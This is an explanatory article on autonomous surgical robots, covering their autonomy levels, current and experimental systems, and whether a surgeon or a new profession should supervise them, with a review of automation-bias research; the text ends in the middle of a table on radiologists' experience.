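# Whether autonomous surgical robots must be supervised by surgeons or by a new health care profession

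## Surgical autonomy and the work of a supervisor

Surgical robots hold and move instruments during an operation. Surgeons have used them since the mid-1980s, and in most robotic operations a surgeon still directs every movement. A few robots work by themselves along a path that a doctor has approved, milling bone for a hip implant or cutting away prostate tissue with a jet of water while the doctor watches. As a robot carries out more of an operation by itself, more of the human work becomes supervision.

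People tend to conflate the question of whether a human must supervise an autonomous surgical robot with the question of whether that human must be a surgeon. A hospital could require a human supervisor for every operation and still give the job to a nurse, a technician or a member of a new profession. Showing that the robot needs supervision does not establish how much surgical training the supervisor needs.

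In March 2017, Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed the scale of autonomy that many later writers use, and asked whether people should trust fully autonomous robots if the robots turned out to outperform humans. Their highly autonomous robot works under "a qualified doctor", and they compare it to a surgical resident, who operates under a senior surgeon. They did not ask who the supervisor should be. One of them, the engineer Rajni Patel, told Western University (2017) that the field needed to clarify the roles of human and machine, which also leaves open who the human should be. A few months later Michael Yip and Nandan Das wrote that more autonomy raises the question of "who is in charge" of the operation. As quoted in The Register's *Robo-surgeons, self-driving cars face similar legal, ethical headaches*, they thought the surgeon, the hospital, the robot's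 designer or the insurer might be to blame for an error, but listed no other clinical profession.

*Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026), by a group mostly from London hospitals, comes closer to addressing whether the supervisor must be a surgeon. It keeps the surgeon as leader and supervisor, but says that scrub nurses may oversee the monitoring of autonomous task sequences and that new jobs may appear, such as an "intraoperative autonomy coordinator" who monitors workflows. People who are not surgeons would therefore do some of the monitoring, but the paper does not address whether such a person could supervise alone.

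### The people in the operating room

The surgeon leads the team, operates, makes most of the decisions and usually answers for the outcome. An anesthesiologist keeps the patient unconscious and stable, and in some situations has final responsibility instead. A scrub nurse works inside the sterile area and passes instruments, often anticipating what a particular surgeon will want. A circulating nurse brings supplies from outside the sterile area. Trainee surgeons and physician assistants may also be present, as may a perfusionist, who runs the heart-lung machine in heart operations.

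Many surgical robots have already moved the surgeon to a console some distance from the patient, while assistants and nurses position the robot's arms, attach them and keep everything sterile. *The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation* (Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues, 2022) points out that even the most autonomous robots in use depend on people to place the patient correctly and to choose the robot's strategy.

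A surgeon at a console is operating, not supervising. With the best-known console robot, Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci, the surgeon moves hand controls and the robot's arms copy the movements while filtering out tremor. Stryker's Mako, an arm for hip and knee replacement, also stays under the surgeon's continuous control. Think Surgical's Robodoc instead follows cutting paths that a computer worked out beforehand and a surgeon approved, according to a passage from the journal *Science Robotics* reprinted in SurgRob's *The grand challenges of medical robotics* (2018). The distinction does not depend on distance, so a surgeon who moves the instruments from another building is still operating.

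In the Harvard Gazette's *Dr. Robot will see you now?* (2025), Pierre Dupont, a Harvard professor of surgery and one of Yang's co-authors, explains that autonomy came to bone surgery first because bone keeps its shape. A clinician can define on a computer exactly how much to remove, and the robot follows the plan. Dupont calls this "a dumb form of automation." Soft tissue stretches and tears, and surgeons rely on feel to judge how hard they can squeeze it, which engineers find much harder to model. Dupont expects autonomy to grow gradually. He raises the prospect of having no clinician involved, but says, "We don't have to worry about that question yet."

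A robot that acts by itself, such as a bone mill, works under supervised autonomy, which means that it performs the task while a person watches and can stop it. The roboticist Ken Goldberg described supervised autonomy this way in 2023, in the set of *Science* articles that opens with Yip and Salcudean's *Leveraging AI for medical image–guided robotics*. His example is debridement, the removal of damaged tissue or foreign fragments from a wound. A robot could search the wound systematically, and the surgeon would step in if it mistook discolored tissue for a fragment.

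### Six levels and four functions

Yang and colleagues took the idea of autonomy levels from self-driving cars. Their scale runs from 0 to 5.

- **Level 0, no autonomy.** The robot follows the surgeon's commands, as da Vinci does.
- **Level 1, robot assistance.** The surgeon keeps continuous control, but the robot guides or restrains the hand, for instance by pushing back when a cutting tool nears tissue that it should not touch.
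- **Level 2, task autonomy.** The surgeon shows where a row of stitches should go, and the robot sews it while the surgeon watches.
- **Level 3, conditional autonomy.** The robot also works out how to do the task, and a person chooses or approves the strategy. One prostate biopsy robot proposes a set of needle targets, which the doctor can change before the robot lines up the needle guide.
- **Level 4, high autonomy.** The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision. The example is the robotic resident.
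- **Level 5, full autonomy.** A robotic surgeon performs whole operations with no human needed.

In 2017 Yang and colleagues called level 5 autonomy science fiction. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* reports that a research robot has since operated on gallbladders from dead pigs without human intervention. This was a single procedure on dead tissue, with no risk of fatal bleeding, and general surgeons perform a far wider range of operations.

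The International Electrotechnical Commission, or IEC (2017), which writes standards for electrical equipment, divides autonomy into four functions in its technical report IEC/TR 60601-4-1: *generating* options for what to do next, *selecting* one, *executing* it, and *monitoring* the state of the patient and the equipment. A person or a computer can perform each function. *Towards Autonomous Navigation in Endovascular Interventions* (2025) describes one way to score them. Each function gets a value from 0 (fully manual) to 1 (fully autonomous), and the normalized sum is the robot's degree of autonomy. If the four functions count equally, a robot that only executes scores 0.25, and so does software that only suggests plans and never touches the patient. Those two products need very different supervision, so the four separate scores are more useful here than their sum.

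Wang, Bai and Ren (2026), in *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery*, describe how a surgeon and a proposed robot would divide the work of removing growths from the lining of the gut. The surgeon tells the forceps to pull back a flap of tissue. The robot generates the detailed motions, tracks the tissue and its own uncertainty, and makes small movements within safety limits. The surgeon selects the task and can override the robot at any moment. The robot shares in the selecting, but only among minor movements that the surgeon's limits allow.

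Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, used the same four functions to sharpen the 0-to-5 scale. Their definitions come to this:

| Level | Generate | Select | Execute | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon |
| 1 | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon, with the robot's help | Surgeon, with the robot's help |
| 2 | Surgeon | Surgeon | Robot | Robot |
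| 3 | Robot | Surgeon | Robot | Robot |
| 4 | Robot | Robot, with the surgeon's approval | Robot | Robot |
| 5 | Robot | Robot | Robot | Robot |

In the last column, the robot monitors its own actions from level 2 upward, but the surgeon still watches. Lee and colleagues describe a level 3 bone-milling robot, TSolution One, whose surgeon supervises by watching the screen and the cutting tool. This human monitoring is added to the robot's own, and its value depends on catching what the robot misses. A robot's level does not determine whether anyone has to watch it, because a surgeon may supervise at any level, including level 5, according to Lee and colleagues.

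*A human in the loop in surgery automation* (Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) argues that as robots become more autonomous, surgeons do less with their hands and more overseeing. It was replying to Yang and colleagues, who wrote of "decreasing human oversight" at higher levels of autonomy. The disagreement is partly about the word "oversight," but the surgeon's work does change. A surgeon who operates by hand watches the patient as part of operating, whereas with an autonomous robot, watching becomes a separate job, and only then does it make sense to ask who else could do it.

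### How many autonomous robots there are

Lee and colleagues also counted the surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023. They searched three databases, identified 49 distinct robots from 37,981 records, and graded each by its most autonomous feature. Forty-two (86%) were at level 1, four (8%) at level 2 and three (6%) at level 3. None reached level 4 or 5. Of the three at level 3, one mills bone, one takes prostate biopsies and one harvests hair follicles for transplant. All three were first cleared by 2015, so the newer robots with any autonomy were at level 2.

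These are shares of models, not of operations, so a robot used in hospitals all over the world counts the same as one that hardly anybody bought. The review excludes robots that deliver radiation, because they make no incision. Its figures stop in December 2023, and *The robotic PIANO*, an October 2026 review of human factors and training in robotic surgery, still relied on the 2015–2023 period to describe the field. The 86% is therefore best read as a historical figure rather than the current state of the market.

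The level 2 group includes CorPath GRX, a robot that steers catheters through blood vessels and automates some of the movements. The doctors who do this work are mostly interventional cardiologists and radiologists, not surgeons. Lee and colleagues use "surgeon" throughout their definitions, but for this machine the word has to mean "the doctor doing the procedure." The IEC uses an even broader term, "operator," and says the operator's role may become more supervisory as autonomy increases.

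### Why the grades disagree

Three papers give different autonomy grades to robots that cut bone along an approved path. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, put robotic bone milling at level 4, along with lasers that reshape the cornea to correct eyesight. They say that heart pacemakers work at level 5 "in all but name." Lee and colleagues graded a bone-milling robot at level 3, the highest level they found. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery*, a 2026 article on dental implants, assigns level 2 to robots that drill the jawbone to a plan on their own.

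Part of the gap is due to scope, since pacemakers are not surgical robots in Lee's sense. The rest is due to the groups' different criteria for autonomy. Gumbs and colleagues consider whether the machine, rather than the hand, alters the tissue, even if it follows a fixed program. Lee and colleagues consider who generates the plan and who selects it. A robot that proposes plans for the surgeon to choose from or revise is at level 3. It would reach level 4 only if it picked the best plan itself and left the surgeon to approve that choice. Lee and colleagues' approach is more helpful for deciding what a supervisor has to do, because it separates the decision from the cutting.

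Papers also disagree about da Vinci's level of autonomy. Justin Opfermann and Axel Krieger, in the same *Science* set as Yip and Salcudean, put it at level 0. Lee and colleagues count that kind of remote control as level 1, and Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues gave it level 2 in their 2022 article. The year before, they had written that most surgical robots were at level 3, but Lee and colleagues put 6% of the robots they counted there. A law that required a surgeon for every robot "above level 2" would cover different machines depending on which paper's ratings it followed.

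### The four jobs of a supervisor

It is safer to start from the work a supervisor would do. *From the operating room to the cloud*, a 2026 article on remote surgery, predicts that the surgeon will become a supervisor who allocates tasks, oversees them and intervenes when the robot goes wrong. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, also from 2026, gives surgeons authority over planning, decisions during the operation and emergency takeover. Neither list distinguishes between taking a task back from the robot and treating an injury the robot has caused. Those need different skills, so supervision is better divided into four jobs, all of which can arise in a robotic knee replacement.

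*Plan approval* means deciding that this patient should have this operation, and accepting the robot's plan for it. For example, a doctor judges that a knee is bad enough to replace, then checks how much bone the software's plan would remove. Plan approval includes the IEC's "select" but begins much earlier, with the diagnosis.

*Monitoring* means watching the robot and the patient for signs of trouble, such as the cutter drifting from its path or the leg shifting on the table.

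*Takeover* means stopping the robot and continuing its task by hand or by remote control. Continuing is harder than stopping, because the person taking over may, for example, have to finish cutting a half-milled bone so that the implant fits.

*Rescue* means treating a complication that the robot caused or cannot handle. If the cutter tears the artery behind the knee, someone must control the bleeding and repair the vessel, whatever state the bone is in. In abdominal surgery, rescue can require conversion, which means switching from a robotic or keyhole approach to open surgery. Rescue is not a separate function among the IEC's four, because those describe the robot's task and rescue begins when that task has failed.

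Today one surgeon often does all four jobs. A hospital could instead have a surgeon approve the plan in the morning, a supervisor from another profession watch the robot, and a second surgeon stay close enough to take over or stop a bleed.

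## What autonomous robots do in surgery today

Autonomous robots in hospitals cut bone, prostate tissue or the cornea, following a plan that a doctor has approved. Machines that aim radiation at tumors and a robot that harvests hair follicles work similarly. Newer research robots compute their movements from camera images during the operation. They have operated only on models, dead tissue and animals, including living rabbits from which one robot removed the appendix in 2026.

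### Bone mills, a water jet and the eye laser

Surgeons first used Robodoc on patients in 1992, to prepare the thighbone for a hip implant, according to *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* (Rivero-Moreno, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024). Its successor, TSolution One, performed its first total knee replacement in August 2012 in Busan, South Korea. With either robot, the surgeon plans the cuts on a scan. The team then fixes the leg in place and registers the bone's position before the robot starts milling. The surgeon can stop the robot with a button.

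TSolution One cannot tell different kinds of tissue apart, as Rivero-Moreno and colleagues point out. It follows its programmed path whether the cutter meets bone or a tendon that has slipped into its way. A robot like this can injure the patient even when it cuts exactly to plan, so the person supervising it has to watch the tissue around the bone as well as the cut.

In *Comparison of Robotic-Assisted and Manual Implantation of a Primary Total Hip Replacement* (2003), Honl, Dierk and colleagues randomly assigned 154 patients to hip replacement by hand or with Robodoc. The system failed in 13 of the 74 robotic operations (18%), and the surgeons finished those by hand, which required them to know how to do a hip replacement. Hips also dislocated more often after robotic surgery, in 11 of 61 patients compared with 3 of 80. The trial is more than twenty years old and tested an early model,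 so it is a poor guide to how often TSolution One fails.

AquaBeam treats an enlarged prostate by cutting away tissue with a high-pressure jet of water. The surgeon looks at the prostate on ultrasound and marks the angle, depth and outline of the tissue to remove. *At the cutting edge* (Khanna, Raison and colleagues, 2025) reports that the robot cannot cut outside these limits and that a surgeon always supervises it. The jet runs while the surgeon holds down a foot pedal. Khanna and colleagues put AquaBeam at level 3, but it would be level 2 under Lee and colleagues' definitions because the surgeon draws the plan.

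*WATER* (Gilling, Barber and colleagues, 2018) compared AquaBeam with the standard operation, in which a surgeon shaves the prostate from inside with an electric loop. The trial randomized 181 men. After six months, symptoms had improved by about the same amount in both groups, and the robot's patients had had fewer complications. Cutting took 4 minutes with the robot and 27 by hand, though the whole operation took just over half an hour either way. The robot therefore works alone for only a few minutes, and the surgeon does the rest of the procedure. That includes controlling bleeding, because a water jet does not seal the vessels it cuts. Whoever supervises AquaBeam has to be able to stop bleeding inside the prostate, or have someone at hand who can.

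In laser eye surgery, an ophthalmologist decides whether the cornea is suitable and enters the correction the patient needs. Software turns the correction into a pattern of laser pulses, and the laser delivers them, usually in under a minute. A camera-based tracker shifts the beam as the eye moves and pauses the laser if the eye moves too far. The surgeon watches through a microscope and can stop the laser by lifting a foot from a pedal.

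In laser eye surgery, a surgeon can almost never take over and finish the task by hand, because the laser shapes the cornea to within thousandths of a millimeter and no surgeon can do that with a blade. If the laser stops halfway, the surgeon either resumes the program or ends the session and plans another. A supervisor therefore needs good judgment about eyes and lasers, but not the manual skill to do the laser's job. Bone milling is different, because surgeons replaced joints by hand long before they had robots.

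### STAR and the plan that changes during the operation

Bone and cornea mostly stay in their planned positions during surgery, but intestine moves. The best-known attempt to handle this movement is the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), which sews together two cut ends of bowel. In this task, called anastomosis, a badly placed stitch can let the contents of the bowel leak into the abdomen. Axel Krieger, now an engineer at Johns Hopkins University, and his colleagues published a version for open surgery in 2016 and a keyhole version in 2022, both of which operated on living pigs.

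A surgeon first exposes the edges of the bowel by hand. STAR then measures the tissue and proposes plans for placing the stitches. The surgeon picks a plan, changes it if necessary and approves it, and the robot sews. If the tissue deforms or moves beyond a set threshold, the robot prompts the surgeon to decide whether a new plan is needed. This process repeats until the bowel is sewn together. The 2022 version has one arm for the suturing tool and another for the cameras. It tracks markers on the tissue that show up in near-infrared light, times its movements to the animal's breathing, and uses a force sensor to pull each stitch to the right tension.

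Rivero-Moreno and colleagues write that STAR matched and even outperformed surgeons. On artificial bowel it made fewer mistakes, and fluid flowed more smoothly through the finished join. Khanna and colleagues claim less, calling its results in artificial bowel and living pigs comparable to those of surgeons using keyhole instruments by hand. In both accounts, the robot stitched well after a surgeon had prepared the bowel. Neither result is strong evidence of how it would perform on a bowel that is inflamed or scarred from an earlier operation.

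STAR's plan can go out of date while the robot is sewing, and someone must then judge a new one immediately. This makes it harder for a surgeon to approve a plan in the morning and leave someone else to watch. A supervisor who was not a surgeon would need either the authority and training to approve stitches or a surgeon who could answer within moments.

### How SRT-H clips and cuts

Krieger's group then built a robot that uses da Vinci hardware and learns from demonstrations. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it on gallbladder removal in *SRT-H*. In an interview for Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025), Krieger divided the operation into three parts: separating the gallbladder from the liver, clipping and cutting the artery and the bile duct, and taking the gallbladder out. SRT-H does the second part, which takes 17 steps. It places three clips on the artery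 and three on the bile duct, and cuts each between the clips.

The software has two layers, both neural networks. Every three seconds, the upper layer takes in the five latest images from the camera above the tissue. It outputs the next step in plain English, such as "grab gallbladder," and a yes-or-no flag for whether the robot needs to correct itself. If the flag is yes, it also outputs a correction, such as "move right arm to the right." The lower layer receives the correction if there is one and the step otherwise, along with current images from the same camera and two more on the robot's wrists, and generates roughly the next two seconds of movement. These timings come from *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

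The robot learned both layers by imitation. People operated it for about 17 hours on 34 pig gallbladders, which yielded 16,000 to 18,000 short demonstrations, depending on the account. In some of them, the demonstrators deliberately put the robot into a bad position, for example with the gripper beside the gallbladder instead of on it, and then showed how to recover. The project page for *SRT-H* (2025) has a video in which the clip applier closes in on both tubes at once, and a correction from the upper layer redirects it to one.

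Recovery matters because errors add up over a long procedure. A robot that got each step right 97% of the time and could not recover from errors would finish all 17 steps in about 60% of attempts.

Kim and colleagues tested SRT-H on eight pig gallbladders that it had not encountered in training. It completed every step on all eight without human intervention. According to ZME Science, it corrected itself about six times per procedure. The upper layer identified the next step correctly 97% of the time and was right about whether to correct 95% of the time, but it chose the right correction only 70% of the time. The wrong choices probably did not cause failures because a new instruction arrives every three seconds, so a poor correction does not last long. The robot can recover from a missed grasp this way, but no later instruction can undo a cut in the wrong place.

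"Without human intervention" also needs qualifying, because the robot paused for people to load new clips and to swap the clip applier for the cutter, which a nurse usually does. It was about 41% slower than the one surgeon the team compared it with, although its movements were shorter and smoother. Krieger said that the team ran it slowly on purpose, because a faster robot would have left them less time to intervene.

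The organs came from butchers, so they did not bleed or move with breathing, and eight organs are too few to reveal an uncommon failure. The team put red dye on the tissue to imitate blood, and the robot handled the change in appearance, but dye does not keep welling up as blood does from a torn artery. SRT-H recovered from its own small errors of aim in these tests, but nobody has tested whether it can rescue a patient from a complication.

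Unlike a bone mill, SRT-H has no set path for a surgeon to approve before it starts. The surgeon can approve the operation and the list of steps, but must then rely on the robot's training or stop it. Krieger told Science Friday that a surgeon would always supervise and could take over to finish by hand. The software also accepts spoken corrections, so a person could redirect the robot without touching the controls.

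### Learned bone cutting

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to knee replacement in *ArthroCut*. Like a bone mill, ArthroCut starts from a surgical plan, but it generates each movement as it goes, using the plan, live images, and the tracked positions of the bones and the tool. The team trained it on recordings of knee replacements in 21 patients. Its software blocks some unsafe commands, such as starting a cut before the saw is lined up.

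In seven runs on artificial knees, ArthroCut made 86% of its cuts successfully, with a tolerance of 1.5 mm. Four of the six kinds of cut succeeded every time, but the cut across the top of the shinbone and one of the angled cuts on the thighbone each succeeded in only four runs, so at most four of the seven knees had all six cuts right. The average makes the system look better than it is, because the implant sits on all six cuts and a patient needs every one to be right. Lu and colleagues found a small gap under the shinbone part of the implant, and they warn that the system is sensitive to losing sight of a tracking marker. An older bone mill that follows a fixed path is less adaptable, but its supervisor knows beforehand where it is supposed to cut.

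### Living animals

In the summer of 2025, researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) reported that a robot trained in simulation had done separate tasks in a living animal. It held tissue aside, picked up gauze and clipped a blood vessel. An assistant might do these jobs while a surgeon operates.

The Chinese company Shanghai MicroPort MedBot reported a longer procedure soon afterwards. On December 24, 2025, its Toumai robot clamped and cut the bile duct of a 30 kg pig, according to The Daily Tribune's *Chinese Robot Makes History by Completing Autonomous Surgery Without Human Intervention*. The robot got 88% of the steps right at the first attempt and corrected the rest, according to Firstpost's *China's AI robot pulls off complex surgery on pig* (2026). Firstpost's headline includes the words "without any human assistance," but according to its text the robot did "nearly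 the entire procedure." This is weak evidence because both articles rely on the company's account of a single animal, and especially because that account leaves out what the people did.

Yee, Oh and colleagues describe their experiment much more fully in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, published in September 2026. They clipped sensors onto ordinary keyhole instruments and recorded a surgeon practicing and performing appendix removals on four living rabbits. From 849 of these recordings, about 135 minutes in total, they trained software to control two robot arms. They then tested the software on four other rabbits, using a live electric cutting tool.

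The surgeon placed the instruments, checked their starting position and handed over control. In three of the four rabbits, the robot grasped the appendix, lifted it and cut it off without the surgeon touching the instruments. The robot's part took 15 to 34 seconds. In the fourth rabbit, a safety check halted the robot at the handover because one arm was in an awkward position, and the team finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation with no visible problems.

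Yee and colleagues do not claim full autonomy, because the surgeon told the robot which phase of the operation it was in by pressing a key. The robot's own software for identifying the phase agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time. In simulation, when the software supplied the phase, the share of attempts that safely reached the point of cutting fell from 81% to 25%. The surgeon was therefore guiding the robot as well as monitoring it. Someone else could press the same keys, but they would have to recognize when the appendix is ready to cut.

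The robot could fire the cutting tool only if several conditions held, including closed jaws and a safety switch under the operator's control. The surgeon could also take back the instruments at any moment, though doing so carries its own risk. The team measured how far each instrument moved from the point where it enters the body, because this movement strains the abdominal wall. The distance never exceeded 0.84 mm under the learned software. Every reading above the 5 mm safety limit that day came while a person was steering the robot remotely.

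In the rabbit experiment, the team first trained the software on dead rabbits, but this made almost no difference once they had all the recordings from living ones. They concluded that a robot that operates on living tissue has to be trained on living tissue. If the same holds for pigs, SRT-H will need demonstrations from live surgery before it can operate on living animals, despite its success on butchers' organs. In July 2025, Krieger named living pigs as the next step.

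Other groups leave the operation to the surgeon and automate the assistant. In *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (Mazza, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a robot grasps the bowel where the surgeon points, pulls it straight and holds it there. It succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts on a model and in 80% of attempts on pig bowel outside the body. Mazza and colleagues also tested it in a living pig but gave no success rate. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, the robot controlled only the camera, but it did so throughout complete operations on living subjects and kept a better view than a human assistant. Robots like these may reach hospitals sooner than robots that perform the operation, but they are little help in deciding who should supervise, because a surgeon is already there to operate.

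Autonomous soft-tissue surgery has not reached patients. *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026) cites a May 2026 review that describes the field as early-stage, with its most advanced demonstrations only in animals and in tissue outside the body. The autonomous robots now available to hospitals include bone mills, water jets and lasers, but few that manipulate soft tissue.

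### Why the humanoid robots do not count

In July 2026, engineers and surgeons at the University of California San Diego reported in *Nature* that humanoid robots had removed gallbladders from pigs. In one operation, a human surgeon assisted a robot, and in the other, two robots worked side by side. ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026) describes the first operation as "led by a humanoid robot," which makes the operation sound more autonomous than SRT-H's work on dead organs.

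UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* describes operations that surgeons controlled from a console. Their movements guided the robots' arms in every cut, so none of the surgery was autonomous. Surgeons already operate this way with da Vinci, but the humanoid robot weighs 60 pounds, compared with about 1,800 for da Vinci. It held ordinary surgical instruments through adapters. The team had to recalibrate the robots several times, and the operations took much longer than with existing surgical robots.

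The experiment bears on access to surgery because a small robot is easier to send to a remote clinic. Michael Yip, one of the experiment's leaders, also wants to develop an autonomous surgical assistant. But the surgeons were operating on the pigs rather than supervising, so the result gives no reason to think that someone without surgical training could have done their part.

### The jobs that remain

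None of these systems decides whether a patient needs surgery, and none has shown that it can treat a serious complication. People therefore still approve the plan and rescue the patient, even where a robot proposes the details of the plan. The systems differ more in monitoring and takeover, because some can detect a problem and a few can correct it. The table's entries for research systems describe what a person did in the experiments or would have to do with a real patient.

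| System | Plan approval | Monitoring | Takeover | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodoc and TSolution One | Surgeon plans the cuts | Surgeon watches the cutter and nearby tissue | Surgeon finishes the bone by hand | Surgeon |
| AquaBeam | Surgeon marks what to remove | Surgeon watches the ultrasound | Surgeon stops the jet and removes any remaining tissue another way | Surgeon, who also controls the expected bleeding |
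| Eye laser | Surgeon sets the correction | Laser tracks the eye; surgeon watches too | Surgeon resumes the program or postpones | Surgeon |
| STAR | Surgeon approves the stitches, and again if the tissue moves | Robot detects movement; surgeon watches too | Surgeon finishes sewing | Surgeon |
| SRT-H | Surgeon approves the operation; no path exists to check | Robot detects errors of aim; a person watches for the rest | Robot retries small errors; a surgeon takes over if that fails | Surgeon; untested |
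| ArthroCut | Surgeon plans the cuts | A person watches the saw, the bone and the tracking | A surgeon finishes the bone by hand | Surgeon; untested |
| Rabbit appendix robot | Surgeon decides to operate and selects each phase | Robot checks its limits; surgeon watches the operation | Surgeon, needed in one of four rabbits | Surgeon; untested |

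## How well people notice a robot's errors

A person has to watch every robot described so far and notice when something goes wrong. Psychologists first studied this kind of monitoring in cockpits and control rooms, and researchers have since run similar experiments on doctors who use AI software. People miss many of a machine's errors, even after long training, though the share varies greatly with the task.

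### Why it is hard to watch a reliable machine

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers bring in a computer because it does a job better than a person, then ask a person to check its work. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. She concluded that an automatic alarm would have to watch for rare faults. But then someone has to notice when the alarm fails, and people stop checking equipment that has worked for a long time.

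The water jet and the eye laser finish cutting well within half an hour, so fading attention is a bigger worry for the longer procedures that researchers hope to automate. Trust is a problem even in short procedures, because it builds from one patient to the next. A surgeon who has watched a laser work correctly a thousand times has little reason to expect it to fail the next time.

People also miss things more often when those things are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. A surgical robot good enough for hospitals would probably make serious errors much less often than one time in a hundred.

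Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on how people monitor automation in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). Complacency means checking a machine too seldom because it has worked well, and automation bias means accepting its output even when it is wrong. They found that experts as well as beginners show both. They concluded that simple practice does not eliminate complacency and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

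In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and two colleagues, participants flew a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system watched the engines. They caught far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. When they had no other task, they caught failures well in both conditions. This suggests that a supervisor who only watches the robot might catch more errors than a surgeon who watches it while doing something else. The experiment does not settle who should supervise, because the automated system failed much more often than a hospital would tolerate.

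PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* lists causes of over-reliance that the 2010 review and other work identified. People tend to choose whatever takes the least mental effort, and they often overrate a machine's ability to analyze. They may also put in less effort when a machine shares the work. Heavy workloads and time pressure, both common in hospitals, strengthen the tendency to avoid mental effort.

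Overreliance can lead a person to do the wrong thing or to do nothing. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* describes a study of failures to act, in which doctors read mammograms (X-rays of the breast) with a computer's help. When the computer missed an abnormality, a significant number of the doctors failed to act on it. Some also decided not to call back patients with ambiguous images because the computer had flagged nothing. A robot's supervisor faces the same risk, since a robot that keeps working without an alarm appears to be working correctly.

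### How surgeons responded to wrong suggestions

Morais, Godbole and colleagues tested surgeons for automation bias in an experiment published in *Surgical Endoscopy* in 2026 and summarized in STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026). Nineteen surgeons looked at 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder removals and accepted or rejected overlaid suggestions about where to cut. Using mock overlays instead of AI-generated ones let the researchers control which suggestions were wrong.

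The surgeons accepted 60.6% of the wrong suggestions (43 of 71) and 76.9% of the correct ones, so they distinguished good advice from bad only weakly. Overall, they made the right choice 65.4% of the time.

Those percentages imply about 160 correct suggestions and roughly 231 decisions in all. Someone who accepted every overlay would therefore have been right about 69% of the time, slightly more often than the surgeons were. The surgeons' judgment still had some value, because it prevented 28 cuts in the wrong place. Accuracy gives such a cut the same weight as a needless rejection, though in surgery the cut is usually far worse.

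The experiment included only 71 decisions. Treating them as independent gives a plausible range of about 49% to 71% for the true acceptance rate, but the real uncertainty is wider because each surgeon made several decisions.

Still frames also leave out most of what a supervisor watches, such as tissue stretching or bleeding and instruments drifting slowly off course. Surgeons might catch more errors in video because they could see a mistake develop, or fewer because they would have to react within seconds and keep paying attention between errors. The surgeons judged each cut before anyone made it, so the task was closer to approving a small plan than to monitoring.

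A mock system cannot show how often real software would be wrong, or whether its mistakes would be easier to spot than the ones the researchers invented. About three in ten suggestions were wrong here. Surgeons would probably stop trusting a real product that made that many errors, but they would have good reason to relax their attention if a robot erred only once in a thousand actions. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well surgeons notice rare errors, which are the main difficulty in monitoring a good robot.

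Not every accepted error is automation bias, because a surgeon might have made the same error without help. In the randomized study *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors who saw a wrong diagnosis from the AI gave the same diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the software ran in the background without showing doctors its output, they still matched its wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47 (40%). The difference was not statistically significant, and most of the agreement would apparently have happened anyway.

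Stricter measures of automation bias produce much lower figures. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) counted only cases in which an expert first judged correctly and then switched to the AI's wrong answer. Among 28 pathology experts, the rate was 7%. In a study described in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery*, cardiac surgeons rated answers from AI chatbots and could revise their ratings after seeing expert reference answers. They changed 7.6% of their ratings from favorable to unfavorable and 2.6% the other way, so they had been somewhat too willing to accept plausible mistakes. None of these figures can replace the 60.6% or be used to estimate the share of a robot's errors that a supervisor would miss.

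Laboratory studies may make people look worse at noticing errors than they are. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the nine tested online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks close to their real jobs. A surgeon responsible for a patient has more reason to check than an online worker paid by the task. But motivation mainly prevents carelessness, and Bainbridge argued that attention fades even in people who are trying hard.

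AI overlays can also help. *Artificial intelligence–based anatomical recognition improves surgeon decision-making during robotic gastrectomy* reports that surgeons watching video of stomach surgery chose better incision lines when software highlighted the anatomy. Expert surgeons scored the lines without knowing which had been drawn with the software's help. Participants always saw the plain video of a case before the enhanced one, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the case twice. The software also left surgeons to draw the line themselves, whereas the mock overlays in the gallbladder experiment proposed the cut.

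### Whether expertise helps

A strong reason to require a surgeon would be that surgeons were much better than other people at noticing a robot's errors. The best evidence on professional experience comes from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with advice from what they believed was a new AI product. The advice was right on the first ten mammograms, to establish trust, and wrong on 12 of the next 40.

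| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
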